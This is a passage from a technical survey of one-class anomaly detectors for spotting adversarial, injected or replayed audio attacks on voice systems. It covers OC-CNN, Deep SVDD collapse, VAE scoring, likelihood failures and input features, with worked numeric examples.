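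Oza and Patel also applied instance normalisation before the classifier because it stabilised training. If this step gives each feature vector a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, every vector of 512 features has a length of √512 ≈ 22.6, so attacks can differ from benign speech only in direction. If benign features lie close to a single direction and the boundary is linear and halfway to the origin, the detector accepts anything within 60 degrees of that direction. Unrelated directions in 512 dimensions are almost always close to 90 degrees apart, so the detector could flag something wholly unlike speech. Ordinary speech with a faint perturbation is unlikely to land 60 degrees away, so the detector would probably miss it. The noise has to skip the normalisation, because otherwise it would also have a length of about 22.6 and the choice of s would hardly matter.

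Noise entries are also independent, and about half are negative, whereas a network's features are correlated and, after some common layers, never negative. A classifier can use any of these differences to separate the training classes, but none of them helps it detect an attack, because an attack's features come from the same network and share the same properties.

### Moving the noise closer

Mukherjee, Roy and Roy (2022), in *OCFormer*, replaced the CNN with a transformer and kept the Gaussian at the origin. Baweja, Oza and colleagues (2020), in *Anomaly Detection-Based Unknown Face Presentation Attack Detection*, still used a CNN but moved the Gaussian away from the origin. They wanted to detect face spoofing, in which someone holds a photograph or video of the victim up to a camera. Because a genuine face and a photograph of it look much alike, they expected the features of the two to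 lie close together, which would make noise at the origin a poor model of the attacks.

They set the centre of the noise from the average benign features in the previous and current batches:

μ* = 0.8 μ_old + 0.2 μ_new

The noise had a standard deviation of 1, and there were 4,096 features, so the shell had a radius of 64. It was now centred on the benign features instead of the origin. If those features lie much closer together than 64, the noise surrounds them. A linear classifier can't separate a shell from its middle, but the CNN's classifier had several layers and could learn a closed boundary.

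On Replay-Attack, a collection of face videos, the new method had an average error of 20.739%, compared with 35.985% for OC-CNN, which did worse than a plain one-class SVM (31.142%). The average error is the mean of the false-alarm rate and the miss rate at the threshold where that mean is lowest. As with the EER, finding that threshold requires attack examples. The new method also had a lower error than OC-CNN on the other three datasets, by 4 to 16 percentage points.

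The paper attributes the improvement on Replay-Attack to the position of the noise, but the method also had a second loss. Pairwise confusion loss adds up the squared distances between all pairs of benign features in a batch, which encourages the network to discard whatever distinguishes one person's face from another's. The researchers also ran their method without it:

| Centre of the noise | Pairwise confusion loss | Average error |
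|---|---|---|
| Origin (OC-CNN) | No | 35.985% |
| Running mean | No | 32.860% |
| Running mean | Yes | 20.739% |

Moving the noise reduced the error by 3 percentage points, and adding the loss reduced it by another 12. The two effects may interact, since nobody tried the loss with the noise at the origin, but the table doesn't support crediting the move with the whole improvement. The sum of squared distances between all pairs in a batch is proportional to the sum of squared distances from the batch average. The added loss therefore does nearly the same thing as Deep SVDD, which pulls benign features towards a centre.

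The study's results are a reason to try noise near the benign features in audio detection, since a perturbed recording resembles the original speech much as a good photograph resembles a face. The study doesn't show how much this would help. Its features came from a network trained on faces, and its attacks were closer to replayed speech than to perturbations. The results also suggest that differences between people caused much of the difficulty. When the researchers trained and tested on the same people, the error on Replay-Attack was 7.334%. Detecting attacks might similarly be easier on one family's smart speaker than on a bank's telephone line, but this would need testing on audio.

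DROCC, another one-class method, makes its pseudo-negatives from the benign examples themselves. As Bagirov and colleagues describe it, the method changes a benign point step by step, using the detector's current decision function to find a point that would count as anomalous. The detector is then trained to separate the two. The original DROCC changes the input, so many of its pseudo-negatives are benign images with some noise added. Bagirov and colleagues changed features in a middle layer instead and got a higher AUC on photographs. It is unclear whether the same choice suits audio, because speech with a little added noise resembles adversarial audio. The method can also work poorly early in training, when the decision function is not yet good enough to guide the search.

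### Deep SVDD

Deep SVDD needs no pseudo-negatives. It keeps the hypersphere of SVDD and trains a network φ, with weights W, to place benign inputs near the centre. For n benign recordings, Ruff and colleagues minimise

(1/n) Σ ‖φ(x_i; W) − c‖² + (λ/2) Σ ‖W^ℓ‖²

The first term is the average squared distance from the centre c. The second adds up the squared weights of every layer ℓ and keeps them small, and λ was only 0.000001 in the experiments. The anomaly score is the squared distance

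s(x) = ‖φ(x; W) − c‖²

If the centre is (3, 4), a recording with features (3.2, 3.9) scores 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.05, and one with features (4, 6) scores 1 + 4 = 5. The detector needs only the trained weights and the centre to compute a score, whereas a kernel method has to store some of its training examples.

A second version, for training data that may contain a few anomalies, brings back the radius and ν:

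R² + (1/νn) Σ max(0, ‖φ(x_i; W) − c‖² − R²) + (λ/2) Σ ‖W^ℓ‖²

Only recordings outside the sphere contribute to the middle term, so training works on those. Ruff and colleagues alternated between adjusting the weights for five passes through the data and recalculating R. As in SVDD, at most a fraction ν of the training recordings end up outside the sphere. MicGuard uses Deep SVDD to detect injected commands, and CODA-OCC builds hyperspheres around features of benign speech.

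Training the features improved detection on some data but not on all. Ruff and colleagues used two image collections with ten classes each, treating each class in turn as normal and the other nine as anomalies. Averaged over the ten classes, Deep SVDD had an AUC of 0.948 on handwritten digits, compared with 0.913 for ordinary SVDD. On the small photographs of CIFAR-10, both averaged 0.648. The comparison slightly favoured ordinary SVDD, because the researchers tuned its kernel on a small set of labelled test images. They also found that the simpler methods did best on classes whose pictures share a broad layout, such as trucks between street and sky, and suggested that local CNN filters may not suit such classes.

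The same paper includes a small test on adversarial examples, with 780 pictures of stop signs for training, and 270 normal pictures and 20 with adversarial perturbations for testing. Deep SVDD had an AUC of 0.803, an autoencoder that flags badly reconstructed pictures had 0.791, and ordinary SVDD had 0.675. The first two are too close to rank with only 20 attacks. The pictures that Deep SVDD scored as most anomalous were a mixture of attacks and harmless pictures that were badly cropped or taken from odd angles. Audio detectors also confuse unusual inputs with hostile ones.

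A hypersphere can also enclose regions that contain no benign recordings. *Restricted Generative Projection for One-Class Classification and Anomaly Detection* (2023) points out that pulling features towards a centre doesn't spread them evenly through the sphere, and shows an example with a large empty region. Suppose that benign features lie evenly along a line from (−3, 0) to (3, 0), with the centre at (0, 0). An attack at (0, 2) scores lower than a third of the benign recordings, although it is at least 2 units from every one of them. Any threshold that catches this attack would also flag at least a third of the benign recordings.

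### Collapse and how to prevent it

A network can minimise the Deep SVDD loss without learning to detect attacks. If it outputs the centre for every input, the average distance to the centre is zero, but attacks also score zero and can't be distinguished from normal audio. Ruff and colleagues call this hypersphere collapse. They proved that certain design choices make it possible, and they avoid it by removing those choices.

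The centre, c, should be fixed before training. Otherwise, the network could set all its weights to zero, output zero for every recording, and place the centre at zero too. Ruff and colleagues first pass some training data through the network, then use the average output as c throughout training.

The centre should be fixed away from the all-zero output, because a centre at the origin would still let the network place every recording exactly on it by setting all weights to zero. With the centre at (3, 4), those weights give every recording a squared distance of 25, so they no longer minimise the distance.

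**The network should have no bias terms.** A bias is a constant that a layer adds to its output whatever the input is. With biases, a network can ignore the recording and output the centre every time. Without them, and with the common ReLU activation (which replaces negative numbers with zero), doubling the input doubles the output of every layer. A constant output would have to equal its own double, so it could only be zero, and the centre is not at zero. Normalisation layers often include a learned shift, which acts as a bias and should also be removed.

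A one-class CNN should use unbounded activations such as ReLU. A sigmoid never exceeds 1, so if some input to the layer is positive for every recording, a large enough weight pushes the output close to 1 every time, and the next layer can use that near-constant output as a bias. ReLU has no upper limit, so it doesn't level off in this way. *Restricted Generative Projection for One-Class Classification and Anomaly Detection* mistakenly says that activations should be bounded.

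Ruff and colleagues also started from the weights of an autoencoder trained on the same data, so the initial features already carried information about the input. The network could still nearly collapse on the training recordings. If padding fills the same part of every spectrogram with the same non-zero value, the first layer could use that constant as a bias. A defender can check for collapse without any attack examples by scoring music, white noise or silence. If these score as low as benign speech, the network has probably stopped responding to its input.

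The restrictions limit which networks a defender can use, since most pretrained CNNs have biases. *Simple and Effective Prevention of Mode Collapse in Deep One-Class Classification* (2020) proposes two additions to the loss that remove the need for the rules on biases and activations. One injects noise and trains with cross-entropy, much as OC-CNN does. The other adds a penalty when the variance of the features within a batch falls below a threshold, which discourages collapse because a collapsed network's features have zero variance. *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* (2020) describes preventing collapse as a recurring question for deep one-class methods. *Interpretable Maximum Margin Deep Anomaly Detection* (2026) still lists collapse among the deficiencies of Deep SVDD, and adds that a centre and radius chosen by rule of thumb may not be the best ones.

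OC-CNN can collapse too. If the network gives every recording the same features, far from the origin, the classifier separates them from the noise perfectly and the cross-entropy is close to zero. Freezing the convolutional layers makes this less likely, but the layers after them have biases and can still learn to output a constant. Moving the noise into a shell around the features doesn't solve the problem, because the classifier can separate a single point in the middle just as easily.

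### Adding a decoder

In *Active Authentication using an Autoencoder regularized CNN-based One-Class Classifier*, Oza and Patel (2019) made collapse costly by asking more of the features. Their application was a phone that keeps checking whether the face in front of it belongs to its owner. They kept the extractor, noise and classifier of OC-CNN and added a decoder, a network of four layers that tries to rebuild the original picture X from its features. The total loss is

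L = L_c + λ_r L_r, with L_r = (1/N) Σ ‖X − X̃‖₁

where L_c is the cross-entropy from OC-CNN, X̃ is the rebuilt picture, and L_r adds up the absolute differences between the pixels of the two, averaged over the N pictures in the batch. The weight λ_r was 1. If all pictures had the same features, the decoder would have to produce the same picture for all of them, and the reconstruction error would be high. The features therefore have to keep information about the input while the classifier separates them from noise. The phone doesn't need the decoder after training, because the anomaly score still comes from the classifier.

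The researchers tested each part separately on three collections of faces. With VGGFace, a network already trained on faces, the AUCs were:

| Dataset | Decoder only | Classifier only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| MOBIO | 0.734 | 0.835 | 0.886 |
| UMDAA-01 | 0.824 | 0.943 | 0.977 |
| UMDAA-02 | 0.634 | 0.639 | 0.895 |

Adding the decoder to the classifier improved results in all nine combinations of dataset and network, by 0.07 on average. The gains ranged from 0.01 to 0.26, with the largest on UMDAA-02, whose pictures vary most in pose and lighting. A partial collapse of the classifier-only version could explain such a large gain, but the paper doesn't report how varied the features were.

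A decoder is less obviously useful against adversarial audio. A phone that checks its owner's face needs features that preserve identity, but a speaker's identity and words are of little use for detecting an attack, and a decoder can't rebuild the recording without them. The face-spoofing study improved its results by discarding identity. Reconstruction error also barely penalizes a decoder for losing the faint, noise-like detail in which a perturbation would appear. If no sample of a perturbation exceeds 1% of the maximum amplitude, leaving it out of a rebuilt waveform adds at most 0.01 per sample to the error.

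The decoder-only version used reconstruction error as its anomaly score. Its AUC was lower than that of the classifier alone in all nine combinations, though by only 0.005 in the closest. This was a weak test of reconstruction as a way to detect anomalies, because it used an ordinary autoencoder on faces, and most of the encoder was a frozen network trained to classify pictures.

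## How a variational autoencoder scores a recording

The decoder that Oza and Patel added to their face detector was part of an ordinary autoencoder, which represents each input as one fixed list of features. A VAE instead represents each input as a probability distribution over a small set of latent variables, the numbers that summarise a recording. One trained VAE gives several anomaly scores, which can rank the same two recordings differently.

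### Encoder, latent distribution and decoder

Chettri, Kinnunen and Benetos (2020), in *Deep Generative Variational Autoencoding for Replay Spoof Detection in Automatic Speaker Verification*, built VAEs that process about one second of speech at a time. One of their inputs was a spectrogram with 100 time frames and 257 frequencies, 25,700 numbers in all, which the encoder reduced to 128 latent variables. A recording passes through such a model in three steps:

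1. The encoder, a CNN, takes the spectrogram x and outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each latent variable. These define a Gaussian distribution q(z|x) over the latent variables z.
2. The program draws a sample from that distribution, z = μ + σε, where ε is random noise with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.
3. The decoder takes z and outputs a mean and a variance for each number in the spectrogram. The means form the copy x̂, and the variances indicate how large an error is normal at each point.

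Without the noise, the encoder could give each training recording an isolated code, and the decoder could memorise what belongs to each. The noise varies each recording's code, so neighbouring codes have to decode into similar sounds. Writing the sample as μ + σε makes training possible because it lets the program calculate how the loss changes with μ and σ, which it couldn't do through an arbitrary random draw.

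### The training objective

Training should make benign recordings probable under the model. The probability density of a recording is

p(x) = ∫ p(x|z) p(z) dz

where p(x|z) comes from the decoder and p(z), the prior, is a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 in every latent variable. Computing the integral would mean running the decoder on every possible z. Training uses a lower bound instead. Multiplying and dividing by q(z|x) turns the integral into an average over samples from the encoder, written E_q:

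log p(x) = log E_q[p(x|z) p(z) / q(z|x)] ≥ E_q[log (p(x|z) p(z) / q(z|x))]

The inequality holds because the logarithm of an average is never smaller than the average of the logarithms (Jensen's inequality). Splitting the last logarithm gives the evidence lower bound, or ELBO:

ELBO(x) = E_q[log p(x|z)] − KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z))

The first term is high when the decoder rebuilds the recording well. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the encoder's distribution departs from the prior. For each latent variable it equals

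½(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²)

which is zero when μ = 0 and σ = 1. Training maximises the ELBO over the benign recordings, or equivalently minimises its negative.

Suppose a model has one latent variable and the spectrum has just two bins, x = (2, 1.5). If the encoder outputs a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5, the KL term is ½(1 + 0.25 − 1 + 1.386) = 0.82. If the noise ε is 0.4, the sample is z = 1.2. A decoder with output (2z, z) and a variance of 1 in both bins then produces the copy (2.4, 1.2), and the squared error is 0.16 + 0.09 = 0.25. Because the variance is 1, the reconstruction term of the loss is half the squared error plus a constant, ln 2π = 1.84, which gives 1.96. The loss for this sample is 1.96 + 0.82 = 2.78.

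That draw of ε gave a lower loss than average. Averaged over all values of ε, the squared error is 1.5 and the loss is 3.41. This decoder is simple enough for the integral to have an exact solution, which gives −log p(x) = 3.34, so the bound is 0.07 too high. This gap is the KL divergence between the encoder's distribution and the true posterior, which is the distribution over z that the prior and decoder imply for this recording. The true posterior has a mean of 0.92 and a standard deviation of 0.41, so the encoder's distribution was close to it.

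### Four scores from one model

The simplest score is the reconstruction error, ‖x − x̂‖², usually computed from the latent mean without sampling. An and Cho (2015), in *Variational Autoencoder based Anomaly Detection using Reconstruction Probability*, proposed using the first term of the ELBO instead. They draw L samples from the encoder's distribution, run the decoder on each, and average log p(x|z). They call the result the reconstruction probability, and a low value marks an anomaly. For a Gaussian decoder with standard deviation s_j at point j, each number in the spectrogram adds

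(x_j − x̂_j)² / 2s_j² + ln s_j + ½ ln 2π

to the negative of the log probability. An error of a given size therefore counts for more where benign audio is predictable.

A third score is the full bound, which adds the KL term. A fourth uses only the latent variables, taking either the KL term alone or the distance between the recording's code and the centre of the benign codes. *Interpreting Rate-Distortion of Variational Autoencoder and Using Model Uncertainty for Anomaly Detection* (2020) recommends using the encoder alone because it is simpler and more efficient than computing a reconstruction error.

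Suppose that the decoder has a standard deviation of 2 in a low-frequency bin, where speech varies a great deal, and 0.2 in a high-frequency bin that is normally quiet. Suppose also that the copy hardly changes from one latent sample to the next, and that σ is 0.5 for every recording. Three invented recordings get these scores:

| Recording | Errors in the two bins | Squared error | Negative log reconstruction probability | Latent mean | KL | Negative bound |
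|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loud benign speech | 2, 0.12 | 4.01 | 1.60 | 1 | 0.82 | 2.42 |
| Speech with a faint whistle | 0.5, 0.8 | 0.89 | 8.95 | 1 | 0.82 | 9.77 |
| Unusual voice, copied well | 0.2, 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.93 | 4 | 8.32 | 9.25 |

Reconstruction error ranks the loud speech as the most suspicious. Reconstruction probability ranks the whistle first, because an error of 0.8 is four standard deviations in a bin that is normally quiet. A latent score ranks the unusual voice first and doesn't separate the other two. The full bound gives high scores to both the whistle and the unusual voice, which helps if the voice is part of an attack but causes a false alarm if the speaker is a customer with a cold.

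An and Cho compared their score with the reconstruction error of an ordinary autoencoder on handwritten digits. They treated each digit in turn as the anomaly and trained on the other nine. The VAE had a higher AUC for nine of the ten digits, with an average of 0.73 against the autoencoder's 0.69. The test doesn't isolate the effect of the score, because the two networks also differed in their layers and training. Comparing both scores on the same VAE would have been more informative.

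For continuous data such as spectrograms, the decoder gives a density, not a probability. Their other argument, that a probability makes the threshold objective because 1% means 1% for any data, is therefore wrong for such data. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, point out that a density at a single point cannot be interpreted as a probability. The density also depends on the units. Halving every number in a spectrogram of 25,700 numbers, and rescaling the model to match, raises the log density by 25,700 × ln 2, or about 17,800, without making the recording any more benign. The defender still has to set the threshold from the scores of benign recordings.

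The paper's text defines the score as an average of log densities, but its printed algorithm averages the densities themselves, a difference that matters to programmers implementing it. If two samples give densities of 10⁻² and 10⁻¹⁰, the average density is about 10⁻², but averaging the logarithms corresponds to 10⁻⁶. Under the printed version, a single sample with a high density can make a badly copied recording look normal.

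### Decoders that copy too much

Reconstruction-based scores work only if a model trained on benign audio reconstructs other audio badly. Training doesn't enforce this, since the loss is computed only on benign recordings. *An Introduction to Autoencoders* (2022) notes the extreme case, in which an autoencoder that has learned the identity function copies every input and can't detect anomalies.

The assumption that anomalies are hard to reconstruct failed in An and Cho's own experiment. When the digit 1 was the anomaly, the AUC was 0.136, far worse than the 0.5 expected from guessing. The ordinary autoencoder and two versions of principal component analysis also had AUCs below 0.25. An and Cho suggest that the models had learned the vertical stroke from other digits, such as 4, 7 and 9, and that a 1 consists of little else. Results were also poor for 7 (0.596) and 9 (0.545). A model trained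 on benign speech could reconstruct an attack just as easily if the attack were made of sounds found in that speech.

In *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable*, Bouman and Heskes (2025) examined why ordinary autoencoders can reconstruct anomalous inputs well. They first proved that a fully trained linear autoencoder projects every input onto the flat surface that best fits the benign data, so it reproduces any point on that surface perfectly, however far the point is from the data. For example, if benign two-bin spectra have equal energy in both bins, between 1 and 3, the autoencoder learns the diagonal line on which the two bins are equal. It reproduces a spectrum of (100, 100) without error, although no benign recording is remotely as loud. It reconstructs (2, 3) as (2.5, 2.5), with a squared error of 0.5. A detector using this error as its score would therefore accept the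 first spectrum and flag the second.

Networks with ReLU activations can behave in the same way beyond the edge of the benign data. Bouman and Heskes's explanation is that far enough from the data, no more units switch on or off, so the network becomes linear. Sigmoid activations, which level off, largely avoided this problem in their two-dimensional experiments. But when the benign data formed two clusters, the sigmoid network also had low errors in the empty region between them.

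They then trained a convolutional autoencoder on pictures of the digits 4, 5 and 7, with only two latent variables. To find an anomaly that the network would reconstruct well, they decoded points across the latent space, fed each resulting picture back into the network, and measured the error. The point (−4.2, −5.2) produced a shape that resembled none of the three digits. Its reconstruction error was 0.014, while the lowest error for any training picture was 8.47. With a network trained on 0 and 1, a mixture of the two digits had an error of 0.022, compared with at least 1.61 for the training pictures.

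These examples were constructed, so they prove that such blind spots exist but don't show how often an ordinary anomaly would fall into one. The blind spots appeared only in some runs, depending on the random starting weights and the choice of digits, and could vanish after one pass through the training data and return after the next. A defender with only benign recordings can't tell from their scores whether a particular network has a blind spot. Bouman and Heskes recommend searching for blind spots directly, as they did, which requires no attack recordings. They suggest gradient-based optimisation where the latent space is too large for a grid search.

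A VAE has some protection against distant blind spots if the detector uses the full bound. A detector that uses only reconstruction error lacks this protection. An input whose latent mean is (−4.2, −5.2) has a KL term of at least ½(4.2² + 5.2²) = 22.3. The mixture of 0 and 1 came from the point (0.535, −0.353), where the KL term can be as low as 0.2, so the bound would give little protection there. These coordinates come from an ordinary autoencoder, which has no prior, so the figures only illustrate the difference.

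One fix is to restrict what reaches the decoder with a memory module, which stores latent codes learned from benign data. The module compares a new recording's code with the stored codes and passes the decoder a mixture of the best matches. The decoder then has to rebuild the recording from benign codes, so it should reconstruct an attack poorly. Bouman and Heskes acknowledge that a memory module can limit the copying of distant anomalies, but say that it severely reduces reconstruction quality and makes training considerably more complicated.

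Vector quantisation is stricter and replaces each latent code with the nearest stored code. Suppose the set of stored codes, called a codebook, contains (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, −1). A recording with the code (4.2, 0.3) is nearest to (1, 0), so the decoder receives (1, 0) and produces the corresponding benign sound. The decoder never receives the original code, from which it might have been able to reproduce the attack. Training adjusts the codebook along with the two networks, pulling the stored codes and the encoder's outputs towards each other. NormDetect, the detector of inaudible commands that Li, Ji and colleagues tested on 24 devices, uses this kind of replacement.

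A quantised model can still reconstruct attacks well. It usually assigns a separate code to each patch of a spectrogram, so 512 stored codes and 100 patches allow 512¹⁰⁰ combinations. The model can therefore accurately reconstruct an unfamiliar arrangement of familiar pieces, much as happened with the digit 1. A small codebook reduces this risk but also leaves out rare benign sounds, which the model then reconstructs less accurately. Quantisation also helps little against a perturbation smaller than the usual reconstruction error.

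Another option is to train the model to undo small changes. Bouman and Heskes describe a method that adds noise to normal examples to make pseudo-negatives, then trains the autoencoder to output the originals. If this worked for adversarial audio, the autoencoder would turn a perturbed recording into clean speech, and the difference between the two would be the perturbation. The method did well on benchmark datasets, but its developers didn't measure how much of the gain came from removing blind spots. Bouman and Heskes are sceptical of detecting anomalies by their distance or density in the latent space, because an anomaly can have nearly the same code as normal data.

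### Latent size and the weight of the KL term

A smaller latent space limits what the model can copy, but it doesn't guarantee that the model will copy attacks badly. The blind spots in the digit experiments appeared even with only two latent variables for images of 784 pixels. A smaller latent space also makes copies of benign audio worse, and a faint attack is harder to detect when the error on benign audio is already large.

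Chettri and colleagues varied the number of latent variables in one of their replay detectors from 8 to 512. With constant-Q cepstral coefficients (CQCCs), a compact description of the spectrum, the EER fell from 33.35% to 28.42% as the number increased. With spectrograms the results were erratic: 31.20% with 8 variables, 26.88% with 16, 36.65% with 32 and 25.73% with 512. Such large jumps between neighbouring sizes suggest that chance differences in training mattered about as much as size. Training also used labelled attacks, so the downward trend with CQCCs doesn't show that a model of benign audio alone should have a large latent space.

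The other setting is the weight β of the KL term, which turns the loss into

−E_q[log p(x|z)] + β KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z))

The two-bin example shows the effect. If the decoder stays fixed at (2z, z), the best latent mean for the recording (2, 1.5) is 5.5/(5 + β):

| β | Latent mean | Copy | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.10 | (2.20, 1.10) | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.92 | (1.83, 0.92) | 0.37 |
| 5 | 0.55 | (1.10, 0.55) | 1.71 |
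| 20 | 0.22 | (0.44, 0.22) | 4.07 |

With β at zero, the best standard deviation is also zero, and the model is an ordinary autoencoder. A large β pulls every code towards zero and every reconstruction towards the average benign recording. At the extreme, the encoder's output no longer depends on its input, and the reconstruction error measures only how far a recording is from that average. In actual training, the decoder would adapt and offset some of this effect.

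Programmers sometimes set β without noticing. If the decoder's variance is fixed, halving it doubles the weight of the squared error, which has the same effect on training as halving β. Adding the plain squared error to the KL term is equivalent to choosing a variance of ½.

### When unfamiliar data looks more likely

The full bound approximates the log-likelihood, log p(x), so it could avoid the weaknesses of reconstruction error if likelihood identifies unfamiliar data. Nalisnick and colleagues tested whether it does by training Glow, a generative model that computes likelihood exactly, on one collection of pictures and testing it on another. They reported the results in bits per dimension, where a lower number means a higher likelihood.

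| Training pictures | New pictures of the same kind | Unfamiliar pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Clothing (Fashion-MNIST) | 2.958 | 1.833 (handwritten digits) |
| Animals and vehicles (CIFAR-10) | 3.464 | 2.389 (house numbers) |

In both cases the unfamiliar pictures received higher likelihoods than the familiar ones. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 dimensions, so the difference of 1.075 bits per dimension adds up to about 3,300 bits per picture. Nalisnick and colleagues saw the same reversal in histograms for a VAE and PixelCNN, a model that predicts a picture one pixel at a time. Averaging five Glow models didn't help. The effect wasn't symmetric, because a model trained on house numbers did not assign higher likelihoods to pictures of animals and vehicles.

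They explain that the house numbers have roughly the same average pixel values as CIFAR-10 but vary less around them. Suppose that benign spectrograms have 25,700 independent numbers with mean 0 and variance 1, and that a Gaussian model fits them perfectly. Apart from a constant, each number adds an average of 0.5 to the negative log-likelihood. If unfamiliar audio has the same mean but a variance of only 0.25, each number adds an average of 0.125. The unfamiliar recording's log-likelihood is then higher by 0.375 × 25,700, or about 9,600. The density is highest at the average spectrogram, even though almost no benign recording is close to the average in every number.

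Two other results support this account. Greying the pictures, which reduces their variance, raised their likelihood, and pictures of a single colour had the highest likelihood of all. The derivation covers only a restricted version of Glow, so the explanation is plausible but unproven for VAEs. If the explanation also holds for audio, a quiet or monotonous recording could look more benign than ordinary speech, whatever command it contains.

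In the Gaussian example, a defender could catch the unfamiliar recording by flagging likelihoods that are too high as well as too low. *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models* (2019) cites earlier work that attributes the failure to ignoring this distinction between likely and typical inputs. But the numbers in a real spectrogram are strongly correlated, so benign scores would spread much more widely than in the example and could overlap with the scores of quiet attacks.

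Likelihood ratios try to cancel the part of the likelihood that has nothing to do with the question. *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2019) trains a second, background model on randomly altered copies of the training data, and scores an input by

log p(x) − log p_b(x)

where p_b is the density under the background model. In the test with clothing and digits, likelihood depended heavily on how many pixels were black, and both models captured this. Subtracting one from the other raised the AUC from 0.091 to 0.996. The models were of the PixelCNN++ type, not VAEs.

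The subtraction can also make detection worse. Suppose the average log-likelihood is −100 for benign audio and −90 for attacks, so attacks look more normal. If the background model gives −100 and −85, the ratios are 0 and −5, and attacks correctly score lower. If it gives −100 and −105, the ratios are 0 and 15, and the error grows from 10 to 15. *Resultant* (2024) shows that on average the method improves on plain likelihood only if the background model gives unfamiliar data a higher log-likelihood than familiar data, which nothing guarantees. *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models* adds that the method requires choosing two settings and that both models must capture the background equally well. It proposes using a measure of the input's complexity instead of training a second model.

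A background model trained on slightly noisy speech might work well for detecting adversarial perturbations. It should give perturbed speech a relatively high likelihood, which would lower the ratio and mark the recording as suspicious. However, harmless speech with a little noise would also be marked as suspicious.

VAEs may need different fixes from other generative models. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) says that average VAE likelihoods differ much less between datasets than those of Glow or PixelCNN, which makes unfamiliar data harder to separate. It suggests this may be because the narrow latent space forces the model to ignore some information. *Likelihood Regret* (2020) reports that many fixes designed for other generative models fail on VAEs, and proposes a score that measures how well the encoder handles a particular input.

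To compute likelihood regret, the program first calculates the ELBO with the encoder's μ and σ. It then keeps the decoder fixed and searches for the μ and σ that give this recording the highest ELBO. The regret is the increase in the ELBO. In the two-bin example, the ELBO of the recording (2, 1.5) rises from −3.41 to −3.34, so the regret is 0.07. Suppose the encoder also outputs μ = 1 and σ = 0.5 for an unfamiliar recording, (−1, 4). The best μ is 0.33, and the regret is 1.38.

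The method relies on the encoder producing good codes for benign recordings and poor ones for unfamiliar recordings. It gives no basis for flagging an attack that the encoder codes well, and a faint perturbation of ordinary speech may be such an attack. It also requires a separate optimisation for every recording, which is a real drawback for a voice assistant that has to respond at once.

### Three VAEs for replayed speech

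Chettri and colleagues tested VAEs on replayed speech and tried three ways of using labelled attacks. None of the three is a one-class detector.

In the first design, the researchers trained one VAE on genuine speech and another on replayed speech, and subtracted one model's score from the other's. This is a likelihood ratio with a model of attacks in place of the background model. The second design was a conditional VAE, a single network that receives a label, genuine or replayed, along with the recording. At test time, they ran each recording through the network once with each label and compared the results. The third design added a classifier to the conditional VAE during training to make the model retain the differences between genuine and replayed speech. They attached the classifier either to the latent means or to the decoder's output, and removed it for testing.

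They used two collections. ASVspoof 2017 contains real replays through various devices and rooms, with 1,507 genuine and 1,507 replayed recordings for training. The physical-access part of ASVspoof 2019 contains simulated replays and is much larger. For comparison they also trained a pair of Gaussian mixture models, an older method that describes each short frame of sound with a weighted set of Gaussians. With CQCC features, the EERs on the evaluation recordings were:

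| Model | ASVspoof 2017 | ASVspoof 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Two Gaussian mixture models | 22.6% | 45.48% |
| Two separate VAEs | 32.37% | 45.53% |
| Conditional VAE | 28.1% | 36.66% |
| Conditional VAE, classifier on latent means | 29.3% | 36.42% |
| Conditional VAE, classifier on output | 29.73% | 36.42% |

Guessing would give 50%, so the separate VAEs were barely better than chance on the 2019 collection. The conditional VAE was clearly better than the separate ones, and the classifier made little difference. On real replays, all the VAEs did worse than the Gaussian mixtures.

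The error rates are high partly because the researchers removed silence from the beginning and end of each recording and kept only about one second of speech. They did this to stop the models from exploiting quirks of the datasets. When they left the silence in and used whole recordings, the Gaussian mixtures had an EER of 10.06% on the 2019 development set, compared with 43.77% on the trimmed recordings.

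Subtracting the scores of two VAEs has another weakness, acknowledged in the paper. Each score is only a bound on the log-likelihood, and the two bounds may be loose by different amounts. If one is off by 0.07 and the other by 1.38, as in the regret example, the difference between the scores shifts by 1.31 for reasons unrelated to how well either model fits the recording.

The latent variables appear to have captured the wrong information for this task. When the researchers plotted them, recordings grouped by sentence, speaker and gender, while genuine and replayed speech overlapped heavily. Giving the conditional VAE a label for which of ten known phrases it was processing reduced the EER on 2017 spectrograms from 29.52% to 25.48%, presumably because the model no longer had to infer the phrase.

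Chettri and colleagues then trained an ordinary two-class CNN on the VAE's residuals, the absolute differences between each spectrogram and its reconstruction. The EER on ASVspoof 2017 was 17.32%, far below the conditional VAE's 29.52%, though the same CNN did slightly better on the original spectrograms, at 16.03%. They conclude that most of the information about replay is in the residual. Reconstruction error sums the same residual into a single number, which discards the pattern across time and frequency that the CNN could learn from.

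## Which features the detector examines

Like a VAE's reconstruction error, the choice of input discards information, but it does so before the network runs, and no later step can restore what is lost. If an attack and a benign recording produce identical features, a one-class CNN or a VAE must give them identical scores, however well it was trained. The input can describe the sound itself, the activations inside the model under attack, or how that model's output behaves.

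### The sound itself

Most audio detectors start from a spectrogram, which records the strength of each frequency in each window of audio. The Fourier transform also gives each frequency a phase, which is the wave's position in its cycle when the window begins, but the spectrogram discards it. Heavily overlapping windows limit the loss, because the strengths in neighbouring windows constrain the phases.

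The mel filter bank, a common next step, often discards more. It groups frequencies roughly as human hearing does, finely at the bottom and coarsely at the top. The filters lie at equal intervals on the scale

Mel(f) = 1125 ln(1 + f/700)

where f is the frequency in hertz. With 20 filters between 0 and 8 kHz, the lowest covers 0 to 190 Hz and the highest covers 6,144 to 8,000 Hz. A log-mel spectrum is the logarithm of the energy in each filter. Suppose that all frequency bins near 7 kHz are equally strong, and that an attack adds a faint tone that makes one of them, 31 Hz wide, ten times stronger. The bin stands out in the full spectrogram. The highest mel filter combines about 59 bins, and its energy rises by only about 30%.

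Cepstral coefficients come from a discrete cosine transform of the log energies. The first coefficients describe the broad shape of the spectrum, and the later ones describe finer ripples. The transform itself loses no information, but many systems keep only the first coefficients.

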